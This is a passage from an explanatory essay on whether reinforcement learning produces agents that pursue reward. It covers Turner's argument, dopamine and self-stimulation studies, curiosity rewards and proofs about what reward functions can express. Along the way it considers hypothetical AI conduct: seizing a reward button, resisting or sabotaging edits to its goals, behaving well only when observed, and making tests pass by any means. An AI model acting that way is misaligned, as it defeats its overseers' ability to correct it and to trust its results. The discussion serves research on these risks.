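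This counterexample refutes the general rule, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning will turn out the same way. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, which biologists worked out only in the 1960s, so evolution could hardly have favoured people who thought about it. A language model, however, may have a concept of reward before it receives any.

Turner also compares AI training to learning during a person's life. The brain has its own reward signals, yet people come to care about dogs and friends, and most don't devote their lives to stimulating their reward circuits. Christiano considers this weaker evidence than the comparison with evolution, because a brain does much more than search for a policy with high reward. He doubts, for example, that fear of death and the desire for one's children to succeed come entirely from reward.

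The comparison with people also gives Turner less support than he might like. He thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signals, so this isn't quite a preference for reward, but it is close enough to show why he predicts only that reward won't be an agent's *main* motive.

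### Would a robot that cares about trash avoid the button?

Turner expects an agent to learn to want something that goes along with reward before it learns to want reward itself. Suppose the trash robot has come to care about getting trash into the bin, and understands its training well enough to predict that pressing the button will make it more likely to press the button again. It would then neglect the trash, and less would end up in the bin, so by its present standards pressing the button is a bad plan. Turner points out that people avoid some vices for this reason, and did so long before they knew anything about reward circuits.

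Jacob Cannell objected that an agent capable of this reasoning could also predict the reward, and that any sensible planner would pursue it. But predicting something doesn't make an agent want it. The robot can also predict that pressing the button will make a click. Cannell's objection works if the robot uses predicted reward to rank its plans, which is what the two of them disagree about.

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, argued that training in a complicated environment tends to reward trying new things in case they turn out well, and that this curiosity might lead an agent to experiment with tricking people. Turner answered that an agent would refine its curiosity as it learned. People who are curious about mathematics and art aren't usually curious about what a life of crime would be like, because they can tell it might change them for the worse.

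The argument depends on the agent having, before it finds the button, a fairly stable goal, a concern for what happens after the present episode, and an accurate idea of how training will change it. A robot with only habits would have none of these, and one that cared only about today's trash might see little harm in a change that affected tomorrow's.

Some evidence suggests that early goals can interfere with later ones. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small neural networks to find coloured shapes in eight-by-eight mazes. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the right object and −0.1 for every other step. They trained 12 agents on a single goal, then trained copies of them on a second goal, for a total of 108 agents. Afterwards they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached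 first, for 276 different pairs.

Agents often continued to value the colour or shape of their first goal, even when the second goal had neither. When the two goals shared a feature, such as being a cross, training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned a much weaker preference for the second goal's new features. This fits Turner's expectation that an agent already pursuing something that earns reward has little pressure to develop a new motive. But the mazes contained no reward button, and the agents weren't reasoning about how to protect their goals, so the experiments don't test whether a robot would avoid the button on purpose.

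Even if Turner is right, designers shouldn't be entirely reassured. A robot that had mistakenly learned to collect white objects would have the same reason to avoid updates that changed its goal. Pope suggests that an AI might want to control the button so that nobody could use it to give the AI values it didn't endorse, which would mean seeking power without seeking reward.

### A schedule of updates

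The mathematics gives more support to Turner's second claim, that reward does not express how good an outcome is. In Geodesic's formula, the update depends on how an action's reward compares with the current average. If the robot already puts trash in the bin every time and always gets a reward of 1, the advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the robot. If the robot usually fails, the same reward changes it a lot, even though a clean floor is just as valuable in both cases.

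The order of training matters as well. Brown and Young found that swapping the two stages could significantly change which objects an agent preferred at the end, when the two goals shared a feature. Training may differ in this way from a list of what the designers value, which would mean the same thing in any order. Designers also add small rewards for signs of progress that they don't value in themselves.

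Several researchers accepted the mechanism but thought Turner made too much of it. Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk had both worked on an earlier paper about trained systems whose goals differ from their training objective. Hubinger replied that designers often write reward functions as objectives, and that an ideal planner such as AIXI would treat them that way. Van Merwijk thought that whether to call the reward function an objective is mostly a question of terminology once we agree that it affects the policy only by reinforcing computations.

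Terminology can still affect what designers do. Turner tells them to stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise, and to ask what kind of thinking each reward will strengthen. Ngo points out that ordinary improvements to the reward function make sense whether designers think of reward as an objective or as a teaching method, since an agent rewarded for lying will probably become less honest. This seems right, and it means Turner's advice changes less than he suggests. His advice does add that a perfect reward function isn't enough, because the same reward can strengthen honest thinking in one agent and strategic thinking in another.

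### Planners that search for reward

In September 2023 Turner added a note saying his essay was about model-free policy gradient methods. This restriction matters because some systems do use predicted reward to choose actions.

AlphaZero, for example, searches through possible moves as it plays and prefers those that lead to positions with a high estimated chance of winning. It is rewarded for winning, so it is reasonable to say that it optimises predicted reward. But its search covers only moves on the board, so it has no way to evaluate reward tampering as an option.

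Turner thinks whether a planner maximises reward depends on how much of its computation is search at run time. He expects AIXI, which does nothing but search, to maximise reward, but he doesn't expect this of a search that relies on a trained network to evaluate positions, presumably because the network's evaluations reflect what it learned in training, which can differ from the reward.

People can also add a search for reward to a model that doesn't search for it itself. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Suppose 1% of the answers contain a trick that fools the reward model into giving its highest score. With one answer, the user sees the trick 1% of the time. With 100 answers, the chance that at least one contains it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The system as a whole is now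 much more likely to show the user the trick, though the language model's motives haven't changed.

### A learner inside the learner

The writer Gwern Branwen has a deeper objection, which applies even to the methods Turner had in mind. A model-free algorithm can train a network that is itself a learner, and this inner learner may pursue reward. The network with a memory that learned when to switch levers is an example.

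If a good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and a bad one 20%, the inner learner might track the odds that someone has swapped them. Say the chance of a swap is 1% at some point, so the odds in favour are 1 to 99. A failure on the lever that was good is four times as likely if the levers have been swapped, so each failure multiplies the odds by 4. After three failures the odds are 64 to 99, and the network should keep pulling the same lever. After a fourth they are 256 to 99, and it should switch. A network that has learned to do this is using a model of its situation to get more reward, although the algorithm that trained it contains no such model.

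Gwern concludes that we can't infer what a trained system optimises from what its training algorithm optimises. Evolution doesn't plan, but it produced people who plan how to win at Go. Conversely, once a network has learned when to switch levers, engineers could replace it with a short rule to switch after four failures, which would need no model of anything.

Gwern's example refutes any claim that policy gradient training can't produce an agent that pursues reward. Turner could reply that the example depends on special conditions. The network received its rewards as inputs, and the right lever kept changing, so no fixed habit would have worked. The task also offers nothing to want except the payout, so it doesn't show whether an agent with something else to care about would pursue that instead.

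These conditions aren't especially rare, though. A coding agent that runs tests while it works sees something very like its reward, and it has to use the results to decide what to try next. From the same results, it could learn to treat a failed test as evidence that the program is wrong, or it could learn to make the tests pass by any means.

### Researchers also select for reward

Both the training algorithm and the researchers select a policy. Researchers try many algorithms, settings and networks, and they tend to keep the ones that score well. Someone could accept Turner's account of a single training run and still argue that the researchers are the ones looking for a system that maximises reward.

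Selecting among several runs can make a large difference for the robot with the button. If we hold the policy fixed, one run of 1,000 episodes has a 41% chance of containing no press. With ten independent runs, the chance that none of them contains a press falls to about 1 in 8,000. If the researchers then keep whichever robot earned the most reward, they will almost certainly keep one that has pressed the button.

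Researchers care about more than the reward, so they would notice the dirty floor and throw the robot away. But they would need another measure to detect that a run had gone wrong, and if they also choose runs by that measure, they are selecting for a combination of reward and that measure. A robot that pressed the button only when nobody could see the floor might do well on both.

In 2019, Drexler drew a different lesson from the same facts. He noted that developers vary and select the algorithms, the algorithms train the agents, and these roles are distinct. Rewards, he argued, guide training and need not be a source of value to the agent. He is right about the roles, but selection by either developers or algorithms can still favour an agent that seeks reward.

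### The premise that Turner withdrew

Turner's case in 2022 relied partly on timing. For reward to become an agent's main goal, he thought, the agent would have to start seeking it early in training, before other goals took hold. But an agent that had just started learning wouldn't know what reward was, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. People likewise come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

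Turner noted at the time that he hadn't analysed what would happen if developers started with a pretrained language model. In December 2025 he withdrew the argument, because the text used to pretrain these models discusses reward and reward-seeking. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur in the first episodes of reinforcement learning, and by his own reasoning, training can strengthen them. In a reasoning model, some of these thoughts are words the model writes before its answer, so training adjusts their probability directly, as it does for any other action.

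A simple calculation shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose a model begins each task with one of two thoughts. It either thinks about doing the task well or thinks about what the grader will reward, and the second thought earns slightly more on average, by an amount Δ. If *p* is the probability of thinking about the grader, Geodesic's formula implies that under the exact gradient it grows at the rate

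$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2\,\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

While *p* is small, its growth is proportional to its square, so a rare thought spreads extremely slowly. A thought that starts at one in a million needs about 40,000 times as much training to reach 50% as one that starts at 5%, whatever the value of Δ. By making a thought more common at the start, pretraining could therefore turn a possibility that was safe to ignore into one that training reaches fairly soon.

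Knowing about reward isn't enough. If thinking about the grader earns the same reward as thinking about the task, Δ is zero and thinking about the grader never gains on thinking about the task. Geodesic found that when two options tie for the highest reward and a third does worse, whichever of the two starts out more common extends its lead. So a model that mostly thinks about the task at the start of training should still do so at the end, unless thinking about the grader earns more reward.

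*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a larger mathematical model in which each task can reward either a skill specific to that task or a general habit of reasoning about what the grader wants. A trick for solving mazes doesn't help with writing sonnets, but asking what will score well might help with both. If this reward-seeking habit gives the AI some advantage at the start, and what the AI learns about it carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, then training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to win out, even when it starts out rarer.

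Turner had mentioned this possibility in 2022 and replied that varied training selects just as strongly for agents that do all the tasks, and that wanting reward is only one motive that would lead them to do so. The new model assumes that thinking about the grader helps and then works out the consequences, so it doesn't refute him. It also leaves out some plausible disadvantages, such as the time an AI system spends reasoning about its grader instead of doing the task.

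Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect standard reinforcement learning to turn a model into a reward optimizer without deliberate encouragement. He regards most of what people call reward hacking in current models as specification gaming, which his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* never ruled out. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, later clarified that a person can accept its basic point and still think some forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

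## Internal reward signals in animals and curious machines

Animals provide the best evidence that a reward signal can produce motives that nobody designed. Rats are not born interested in levers, but a rat that gets food by pressing one soon works hard to press it. An animal's reward system is in its brain, so neuroscientists can record from the system, stimulate it or disable part of it, and see what happens to the animal's motives.

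### Predicting a drop of juice

Much of this research concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain cells deep in the brain release. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that these cells signal a *reward prediction error*, which is positive when things go better than the animal predicted and negative when they go worse:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

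Here r is the reward the animal has just received, V is its prediction of all the reward still to come, and γ is the discount factor. DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games, learns from an error of the same form.

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment and a drop of juice, worth 1, follows one step later. Suppose also that γ is 1 and that the light's value changes by half of each error the juice produces. On the first trial nothing predicts the juice, so the error is 1 and the light's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial the light produces an error of 0.5, because it arrives unexpectedly and now predicts juice, and the juice produces an error of only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

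| Trial | Light's value beforehand | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After many trials, but no juice comes | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Recordings from single dopamine cells in monkeys follow this pattern closely. In one task, a monkey got juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells' firing dropped below its resting rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Juice that came half a second early or late brought the burst back. Schultz and colleagues report that each of these responses occurred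 in 55% to 80% of the dopamine cells.

The theory also explains a puzzling result called *blocking*. If a light always comes before food, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If a sound then accompanies the light, and food still follows, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food perfectly, so the rat has no prediction error to learn from.

This shows how interest in one thing can grow out of interest in another. The monkey comes to care about a light because of the juice, much as the trash robot comes to value gripping a cup. But r is an input to the formula, and the monkey liked juice before the experiment began. Schultz and colleagues note that a brain would need access to some measure of reward before it could compute the error, and that in engineered systems the design goals determine what counts as reward. Schroeder's theory of desire, which defines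 desire by its role in this kind of learning, also has to start with something that already works as a reward.

Later research has complicated the idea that dopamine carries one all-purpose number. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, cite a 2024 study in which individual dopamine cells signalled errors about different features of a situation. They also cite 2025 work on several independent pathways that carry rewards from inside the body to the dopamine system. In *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (2015), Schultz still described dopamine cells as sending out a global reward signal, but added that other cells send more selective ones. The 1997 paper had already pointed out that with only one number, an animal might not be able to tell which kind of reward caused an error, and so might learn to approach food when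 it is thirsty.

If an animal has several internal reward signals, its motives have several sources, but this hardly weakens the case that internal signals produce them. A more serious challenge to that case is that dopamine may affect how strongly an animal wants something now, as well as what it learns for next time.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

James Olds discovered self-stimulation partly by luck. According to a biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he put a rat in an open field and used a hand-held button to send quarter-second electrical pulses through an electrode in its brain. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last pulse.

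Olds and Milner (1954) reported the follow-up in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. They gave rats a lever that delivered a brief electrical pulse, often to the septal area in the middle of the brain. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the rats pressed continually for the pulse alone, which reinforced pressing about as well as natural rewards do. The effect depended on the electrode's location. In an early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats repeatedly stimulated themselves at 36 of the points and avoided stimulation at 11.

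At the time, many psychologists thought that animals work only to relieve a need or discomfort, such as hunger. Olds saw self-stimulation as a challenge to this theory because the rats were working to get stimulation rather than to relieve a discomfort. Later experimenters found that rats often chose the stimulation over food and sex.

This is a very clear case of a signal creating a motive. A rat with no interest in a lever became strongly interested in it, though the lever provided nothing its body needed. The result also seems to match Cohen's prediction, since an animal that could reach its own reward system neglected the things that system normally responds to.

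But the experimenters implanted the electrode, connected the lever and made sure that a pulse was easy to find. No rat worked out that it had a reward system and looked for a way to stimulate it, and none had to solve the exploration problem that Turner emphasises. His account also predicts that a pulse will strengthen whatever the rat did just before it. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can become strongly attached to a reward button once it has pressed one, but not that it would seek a button it had never tried.

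### Mice without dopamine

Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, separate three parts of reward that people usually experience together. *Learning* covers associations and knowledge about rewards, *liking* is the pleasure of getting one, and *wanting* is the attraction to a reward or a sign of it. Researchers judge liking in rats from their face and paw movements. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws after a sweet taste, and gape after a nasty one.

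In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed that dopamine is responsible for wanting rewards but isn't needed for liking them or learning about them. The most direct test uses mice that can't make dopamine.

In the original study, *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic* (1995), geneticists created such mice by disabling a gene for an enzyme that dopamine cells need. Without treatment, the mice stopped feeding a few weeks after birth and starved even with tasty food beside them, though the relevant brain circuits looked mostly normal. Within minutes of an injection of L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, they ate more than ordinary mice.

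Mice without dopamine hardly move, so they can't show what they have learned. Experimenters gave some of them caffeine, which gets them moving without restoring dopamine. In a T-shaped maze with food in one arm, the caffeinated mice chose arms at random but ate the food whenever they found it. The mice then got L-DOPA, which restores dopamine, and preferred the correct arm on the first day, so they must have learned where the food was while they had no dopamine. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a commentary on this experiment, concludes that the mice could learn about rewards and like them, but couldn't want them in the normal way. On this reading, knowing where the food was motivated the mice only when their dopamine returned.

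Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues report a less clear result from a second experiment in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (2006). They trained ten dopamine-deficient mice to press levers while on L-DOPA, then made only one of two levers deliver food. Over 12 daily sessions, five mice on L-DOPA came to prefer the working lever, while five on caffeine did not. When the caffeine group switched to L-DOPA, it had to learn the preference gradually, though somewhat faster than the first group. Dopamine therefore seems to matter for some kinds of learning as well as for wanting. But the caffeinated mice often wandered around after pressing the lever and found the pellet much later, perhaps too late to connect the two.

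Extra dopamine increases wanting. Mice in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) had 70% more dopamine than usual at the junctions between cells. They set off sooner and paused less on the way to a sweet reward, but their reactions to the taste of sugar showed no extra pleasure.

An animal without dopamine may still have motives. Fujita, Hagino and colleagues (2017), in *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, filmed groups of six mice in their home cages at night. Three days after their last dose of L-DOPA, the dopamine-deficient mice started feeding about as often as ordinary mice and spent about as long at it, although they ate less. They were given soft gel because they have difficulty eating hard pellets. Their apparent lack of desire for food may therefore be partly difficulty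 in eating, and some of the desire may not depend on dopamine.

### The salt cue

For *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge fitted 12 rats with tubes that could squirt liquid into their mouths. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, with its own sound, the rat got a squirt of water about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The liquid arrived whether or not the rat touched the levers. The rats quickly learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to retreat from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

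After at least 50 pairings, the rats received injections that made their brains react as if their bodies were short of sodium, a state they had presumably never been in before. The next day, the salt lever appeared without the salt water. The rats went straight to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, even though the salt water had always tasted disgusting to them. Most of them also licked their lips or paws towards the end of the lever's appearances, as if they already liked the taste. The other two levers became no more attractive. Several days later, when the rats' sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever lost most of its appeal.

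A learner that only stores values from past rewards can't do this. Every experience with the salt lever had been bad, so its stored value was negative, and only new, pleasant experiences could have raised it. Robinson and Berridge use a formula in which the current state of the body alters the stored value at the moment the animal meets the cue:

$$\tilde V(s_t) = (r_t + \log\kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

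The factor κ (kappa) is 1 in the state in which the animal was trained, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value doesn't change. If the salt lever has a learned value of −2, nothing further follows it, and a lack of sodium raises log κ to 3, the lever's value rises to +1. This describes the reversal but doesn't explain why only the salt lever's value rose. A general boost would also have raised the values of the sugar and control levers, so the change must depend on what each lever predicts, and the rats must have remembered that this one predicted salt.

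Training had therefore taught the rats a fact about the lever and made them dislike it. The new motive came from combining that fact with an evolved appetite for salt. This favours Hawkins's view that older parts of the brain determine what is good, but those parts have no built-in information about levers, so the lever became attractive only because of what the rats had learned.

Rats aren't always this flexible. In some experiments, a rat wouldn't start working for salt until it had tasted salt in the new state, just as the rats that pulled a chain and pressed a lever had to retaste the sugar. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue makes the difference, because the cue can itself become attractive.

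### Searching for a reward function

In animals, evolution ultimately determines what counts as a reward. Hamidi and Deacon discuss theories in which reward comes from keeping the body within safe limits, so that water is much more rewarding to a dehydrated animal than to one that has just drunk. These theories explain why an animal's rewards change from hour to hour, but they still rely on evolution to set the limits.

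Satinder Singh, later a co-author of *Reward is enough*, simulated this process with Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They separated two things that designers usually treat as one. The *fitness function* F measures how well an agent's life went, and the reward function is what the agent learns from. A search then tries many reward functions, lets an agent live and learn with each one, and keeps the best:

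$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(\text{life of an agent that learns from } r)\big]$$

The search found reward functions that worked better than a copy of F. In one simulation, agents lived in a small grid with two boxes, and their fitness depended only on how much they ate. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of each agent's life. The best reward functions also rewarded agents for opening boxes, so the agents were already good at it when the food appeared. In another simulation, agents could eat only when they weren't thirsty. Fitness again depended only on eating, but the best reward functions also penalised thirst.

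The difference arises because the learner is limited. An agent with unlimited time and perfect planning would do at least as well with F itself, but a simple learner with a short life does better with rewards that arrive early and often. People's appetites for food and sex probably play the same role in natural selection.

This makes it harder to say who supplies a motive. Singh, Lewis and Barto chose the measure of fitness and the range of reward functions to search, but they did not decide that the agents should open empty boxes. An agent that still opened them when food was available elsewhere would be pursuing something its designers valued only as a means.

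A similar search might take place within one lifetime. Some neuroscientists think that patterns of brain activity copy themselves with small changes and compete. Hamidi and Deacon suggest that the competing patterns could include reward functions. If so, a brain could revise what it finds rewarding as well as learn how to get it, but this is still speculation.

### Curiosity as a reward

Designers can also give a machine an internal reward that isn't tied to any particular task. A common version rewards it for encountering things it failed to predict:

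$$r^{\text{curiosity}}_t=\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

Here s is what the machine observes next and ŝ is what it predicted. Suppose the trash robot represents a closed door as 0 and an open one as 1. The first time it pushes a door, it predicts 0 and observes 1, so it earns a curiosity reward of 1. After some practice it predicts 0.9 and earns only 0.01, and by then other things earn it more. Dopamine cells behave a little like this. They respond to new things that catch an animal's attention, but the response to most of them disappears after a few exposures.

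The rule has a well-known flaw, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Suppose the robot finds a screen whose one pixel is randomly 0 or 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the robot receives a reward of 0.25 at every step for as long as it watches. One remedy is to reward *progress* in prediction, meaning the fall in error. The robot then receives a total reward of 0.99 from the door as its error falls from 1 to 0.01, and none from the screen, because its error there never falls.

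Designers may need to specify very little when they build a robot to be curious. The formula contains nothing about doors, yet the robot will learn to push them, and it may learn many other skills its designers never thought of. It may also learn to stare at a screen, which they didn't want. Hawkins could fairly say that the designers gave the robot a motive by writing the formula, but they didn't choose what it would be curious about.

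### Turning reward into goals

A learner can tell from a high reward that something went well, but not what it was. In *Where Do Goals Come From?* (2014), developmental robotics researchers Matthias Rolf and Minoru Asada proposed that an agent could find its own goals by looking for simple structure behind its rewards.

Suppose a robot arm gets more reward the closer its hand is to a cup, but has no concept of a hand or a cup. Its camera images contain thousands of numbers. Rolf and Asada's method is meant to explain the reward with two quantities made up of far fewer numbers. One depends only on the situation, and here would correspond to the cup's position. The other also depends on what the robot does, and would correspond to the hand's position. Reward is high when the two match. The robot can then treat the first quantity as a goal and the second as its own effect on the world, and choose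 movements that make them match.

One experiment used a reward that was unrelated to reaching and depended only on how visually striking a scene was. With this reward, the learner formed representations of itself and of targets that were good enough for it to reach deliberately. So a goal can develop from a generic reward even if nobody specifies the goal.

Rolf and Asada also showed that their method can explain any reward function in terms of goals. This makes the method widely applicable, but finding such an explanation isn't evidence that an agent has the goal. A model-free robot might get the same rewards purely from habit. An agent has the goal only if it uses that goal to choose its actions, as the reaching robot does.

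### Desires that reward keeps editing

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes describes a learner with a built-in reward system and learned goals. It has a model of the world and a separate set of ratings for how desirable each imagined situation is. It makes plans and carries out the one it rates highest. It can't look up its reward function, so it has to learn the ratings from experience.

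At first the learner has no desires. Whenever it gets more or less reward than its ratings predicted, a simple process adjusts those ratings. If it rated something at 10 points and the reward is −5, the process lowers the rating of whatever the learner was thinking about at the time. Byrnes compares this process to a demon that edits an agent's desires without understanding them. The agent and the demon together form a system that maximises reward, but the agent itself is trying to get the things it has come to desire, such as food or friendship.

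The agent could also come to desire reward if it was thinking about reward when it received an unexpected amount. Byrnes distinguishes a weak desire for reward, which competes with other desires, from a strong one, where the agent cares about nothing else. He thinks nearly everyone has something like the weak form and almost nobody has the strong form, though he isn't sure that wanting to feel good is the same as wanting the brain's reward signal.

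Blocking gives a reason to think that a desire for the brain's own reward signals might never form. A child learns that sweets predict certain rewards. Years later she learns that signals in her brain predict the same rewards. But she already expects the rewards when she eats sweets, so there is no prediction error, and nothing makes the idea of brain signals more attractive. She knows about the signals without wanting them, much as a rat in a blocking experiment hears a new sound but learns nothing from it.

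Blocking gives this protection only while the agent's existing desires predict the reward correctly. If the trash robot expects a reward of 1 and a button delivers 10, the prediction error is 9, and the button or the reward itself may get the credit. The rats with electrodes presumably learned to press the lever in this way. The argument also requires that the learner can know about a reward without desiring it. R-Max, the planner that looks up predicted rewards in a table, can't do this, so if it learned that a button gave a reward of 10, it would immediately want to press it. Byrnes concludes only that a robot with a reward button might or might not try to grab it.

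An agent that understands this arrangement may also care about whether its desires are edited. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if his taste in ice cream changed from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. He expects that a capable machine would, by default, likewise try to sabotage the process that edits its desires, though he thinks it could also come to value the editing and want it to continue.

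Byrnes adds a second layer to explain flexible behaviour like that of the salt-starved rats. The learned part of the brain predicts facts about a plan, for instance that it will lead to eating salt. Older areas, which monitor the body directly, then assign a value to that outcome based on the body's current needs. A rat short of sodium can therefore find a salty plan attractive without first learning its value by trial and error. Byrnes thinks a similar design could let people change a machine's motives immediately, but he doesn't have a detailed plan for building it.

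### What fixes the signal

Amir and colleagues question the usual view that reward comes first and goals develop from it. They argue that an animal typically has no fixed reward function, because what it finds rewarding depends on its current goal. A rat in a maze prefers paths that lead to food when it is hungry and different paths when it is thirsty. This is a good reason not to treat an animal's rewards as fixed. But the rat's thirst comes from a body that evolved to produce it, not from the rat's own choice.

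Hawkins can argue that all these motives depend on something unlearned, such as an appetite for salt or a formula for curiosity. His critics can argue that neither evolution nor any programmer specified a desire for a particular metal lever or an empty box. Designers who want a machine without motives would have to leave out the reward signal. If they include it, they can't expect to have specified everything the machine will come to want.

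## What a reward function can and cannot specify

Even if a machine came to want exactly what its reward function measures, its designers would still have to express what they want as a reward function, and some goals are hard or impossible to express that way.

In 2004, Richard Sutton, who later co-wrote *Reward is enough*, proposed a more basic claim, the *reward hypothesis*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. Murphy points out that whether this is true depends on what we mean by "goals and purposes", and researchers have since tried to make this precise.

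### Two rooms and two colours of bin

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learner only through rewards. If the task is a list of acceptable policies, the designer succeeds when every acceptable policy has a higher expected return than every unacceptable one. The reward function has to be *Markov*, meaning each reward depends only on the latest step.

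Suppose the trash robot alternates between two rooms regardless of its actions, and each room has a blue bin and a green bin. The company that collects the trash wants it all in bins of one colour, but doesn't care which. It is acceptable for the robot to use blue in both rooms or green in both, but not to mix the colours.

Let R₁ and R₂ be the rewards for using a given colour in the first and second room, and let d₁ and d₂ be the number of visits to each room, with later visits discounted. The robot's choices don't affect where it goes, so d₁ and d₂ are the same for every policy. The value of using colour *x* in the first room and colour *y* in the second is

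$$V(x,y)=d_1R_1(x)+d_2R_2(y)$$

It follows that

$$V(\text{blue},\text{blue})+V(\text{green},\text{green})=V(\text{blue},\text{green})+V(\text{green},\text{blue})$$

because both sides contain the same four terms. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right. So no Markov reward function can express this task. For example, suppose blue contributes 3 and green 2 in the first room, while blue contributes 1 and green 4 in the second. The acceptable policies are then worth 4 and 6, but one of the mixed policies is worth 7.

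Abel and colleagues use the opposite task, in which the two actions must differ. They prove that no reward function can express it, whatever the discount factor is and even if the actions affect where the agent goes. They also generated random lists of acceptable policies in small simulated worlds, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some lists had no matching reward function, and this happened more often when the policies on a list were very different from each other. When a suitable reward function exists, their algorithm can find it efficiently.

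They also show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two offices even though no single reward function works in both. Designers therefore need to know where the robot will work.

The designers can easily solve the problem with the bins by having the robot's state record the colour it used last and giving a reward of 1 whenever the next choice matches. The reward function is therefore limited by the information it receives. This limit probably matters less for language models, whose state includes everything they have written so far, and whose graders can score a whole answer at the end.

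### When rewards are enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals a Markov reward function can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. They also let the discount factor vary from step to step. A suitable reward function exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

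- *Completeness.* Given any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.
- *Independence.* If you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity.* If you prefer an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, there is some gamble between the apple and the chocolate that you like exactly as much as the banana.
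- *Temporal γ-indifference.* Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic theory of rational choice. They guarantee that we can give every history a value. A designer could then reward each step by how much it changed the value of the history so far, but might have to remember the entire history to do so. The fifth condition makes this memory unnecessary. If *u* is the value of a history and *t* is the added step, it requires that

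$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)],\qquad 0\le\gamma(t)\le 1$$

The bin task breaks this condition. Let A be using blue in the second room and B be using green there. If the robot used blue in the first room, A is better, so u(A) − u(B) must be positive. If it used green, B is better, so the same difference must be negative.

Other goals violate independence. Suppose the designers want the robot to collect as much trash as possible while breaking at most half a vase a day on average. A careful plan collects 5 pieces a day and breaks nothing, while a reckless plan collects 10 and breaks one vase, so the designers prefer the careful plan. Now suppose a coin flip decides each morning whether the robot works at all. The reckless plan now breaks half a vase a day on average, which the designers allow, and collects an average of 5 pieces, while the careful plan collects 2.5. The designers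 now prefer the reckless plan, even though the coin flip affected both plans equally. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints on averages don't always fit the reward hypothesis.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a reward function can't express a goal if it involves values that we can't compare or measure on a common scale. Some philosophers think justice and mercy are like this. Designers can express more by using several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. For example, designers might want an office robot to use the same colour in two rooms. One reward could be +1 for blue in the first room and −1 for blue in the second, with the rooms weighted equally, and another could be the reverse. A robot that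 sticks to one colour gets a total of zero on both rewards, while a robot that mixes colours gets a negative total on one of them, so the designers can require that neither total is negative.

The reward hypothesis therefore holds only for goals with a certain structure. In practice, this probably causes designers little trouble, because they can often make the reward function depend on more of the history. Finding a suitable reward function is a bigger problem, even when they know one exists. The proof also concerns the designer's preferences, and it doesn't show that an agent trained on the reward will come to share them.

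### Different rewards for the same task

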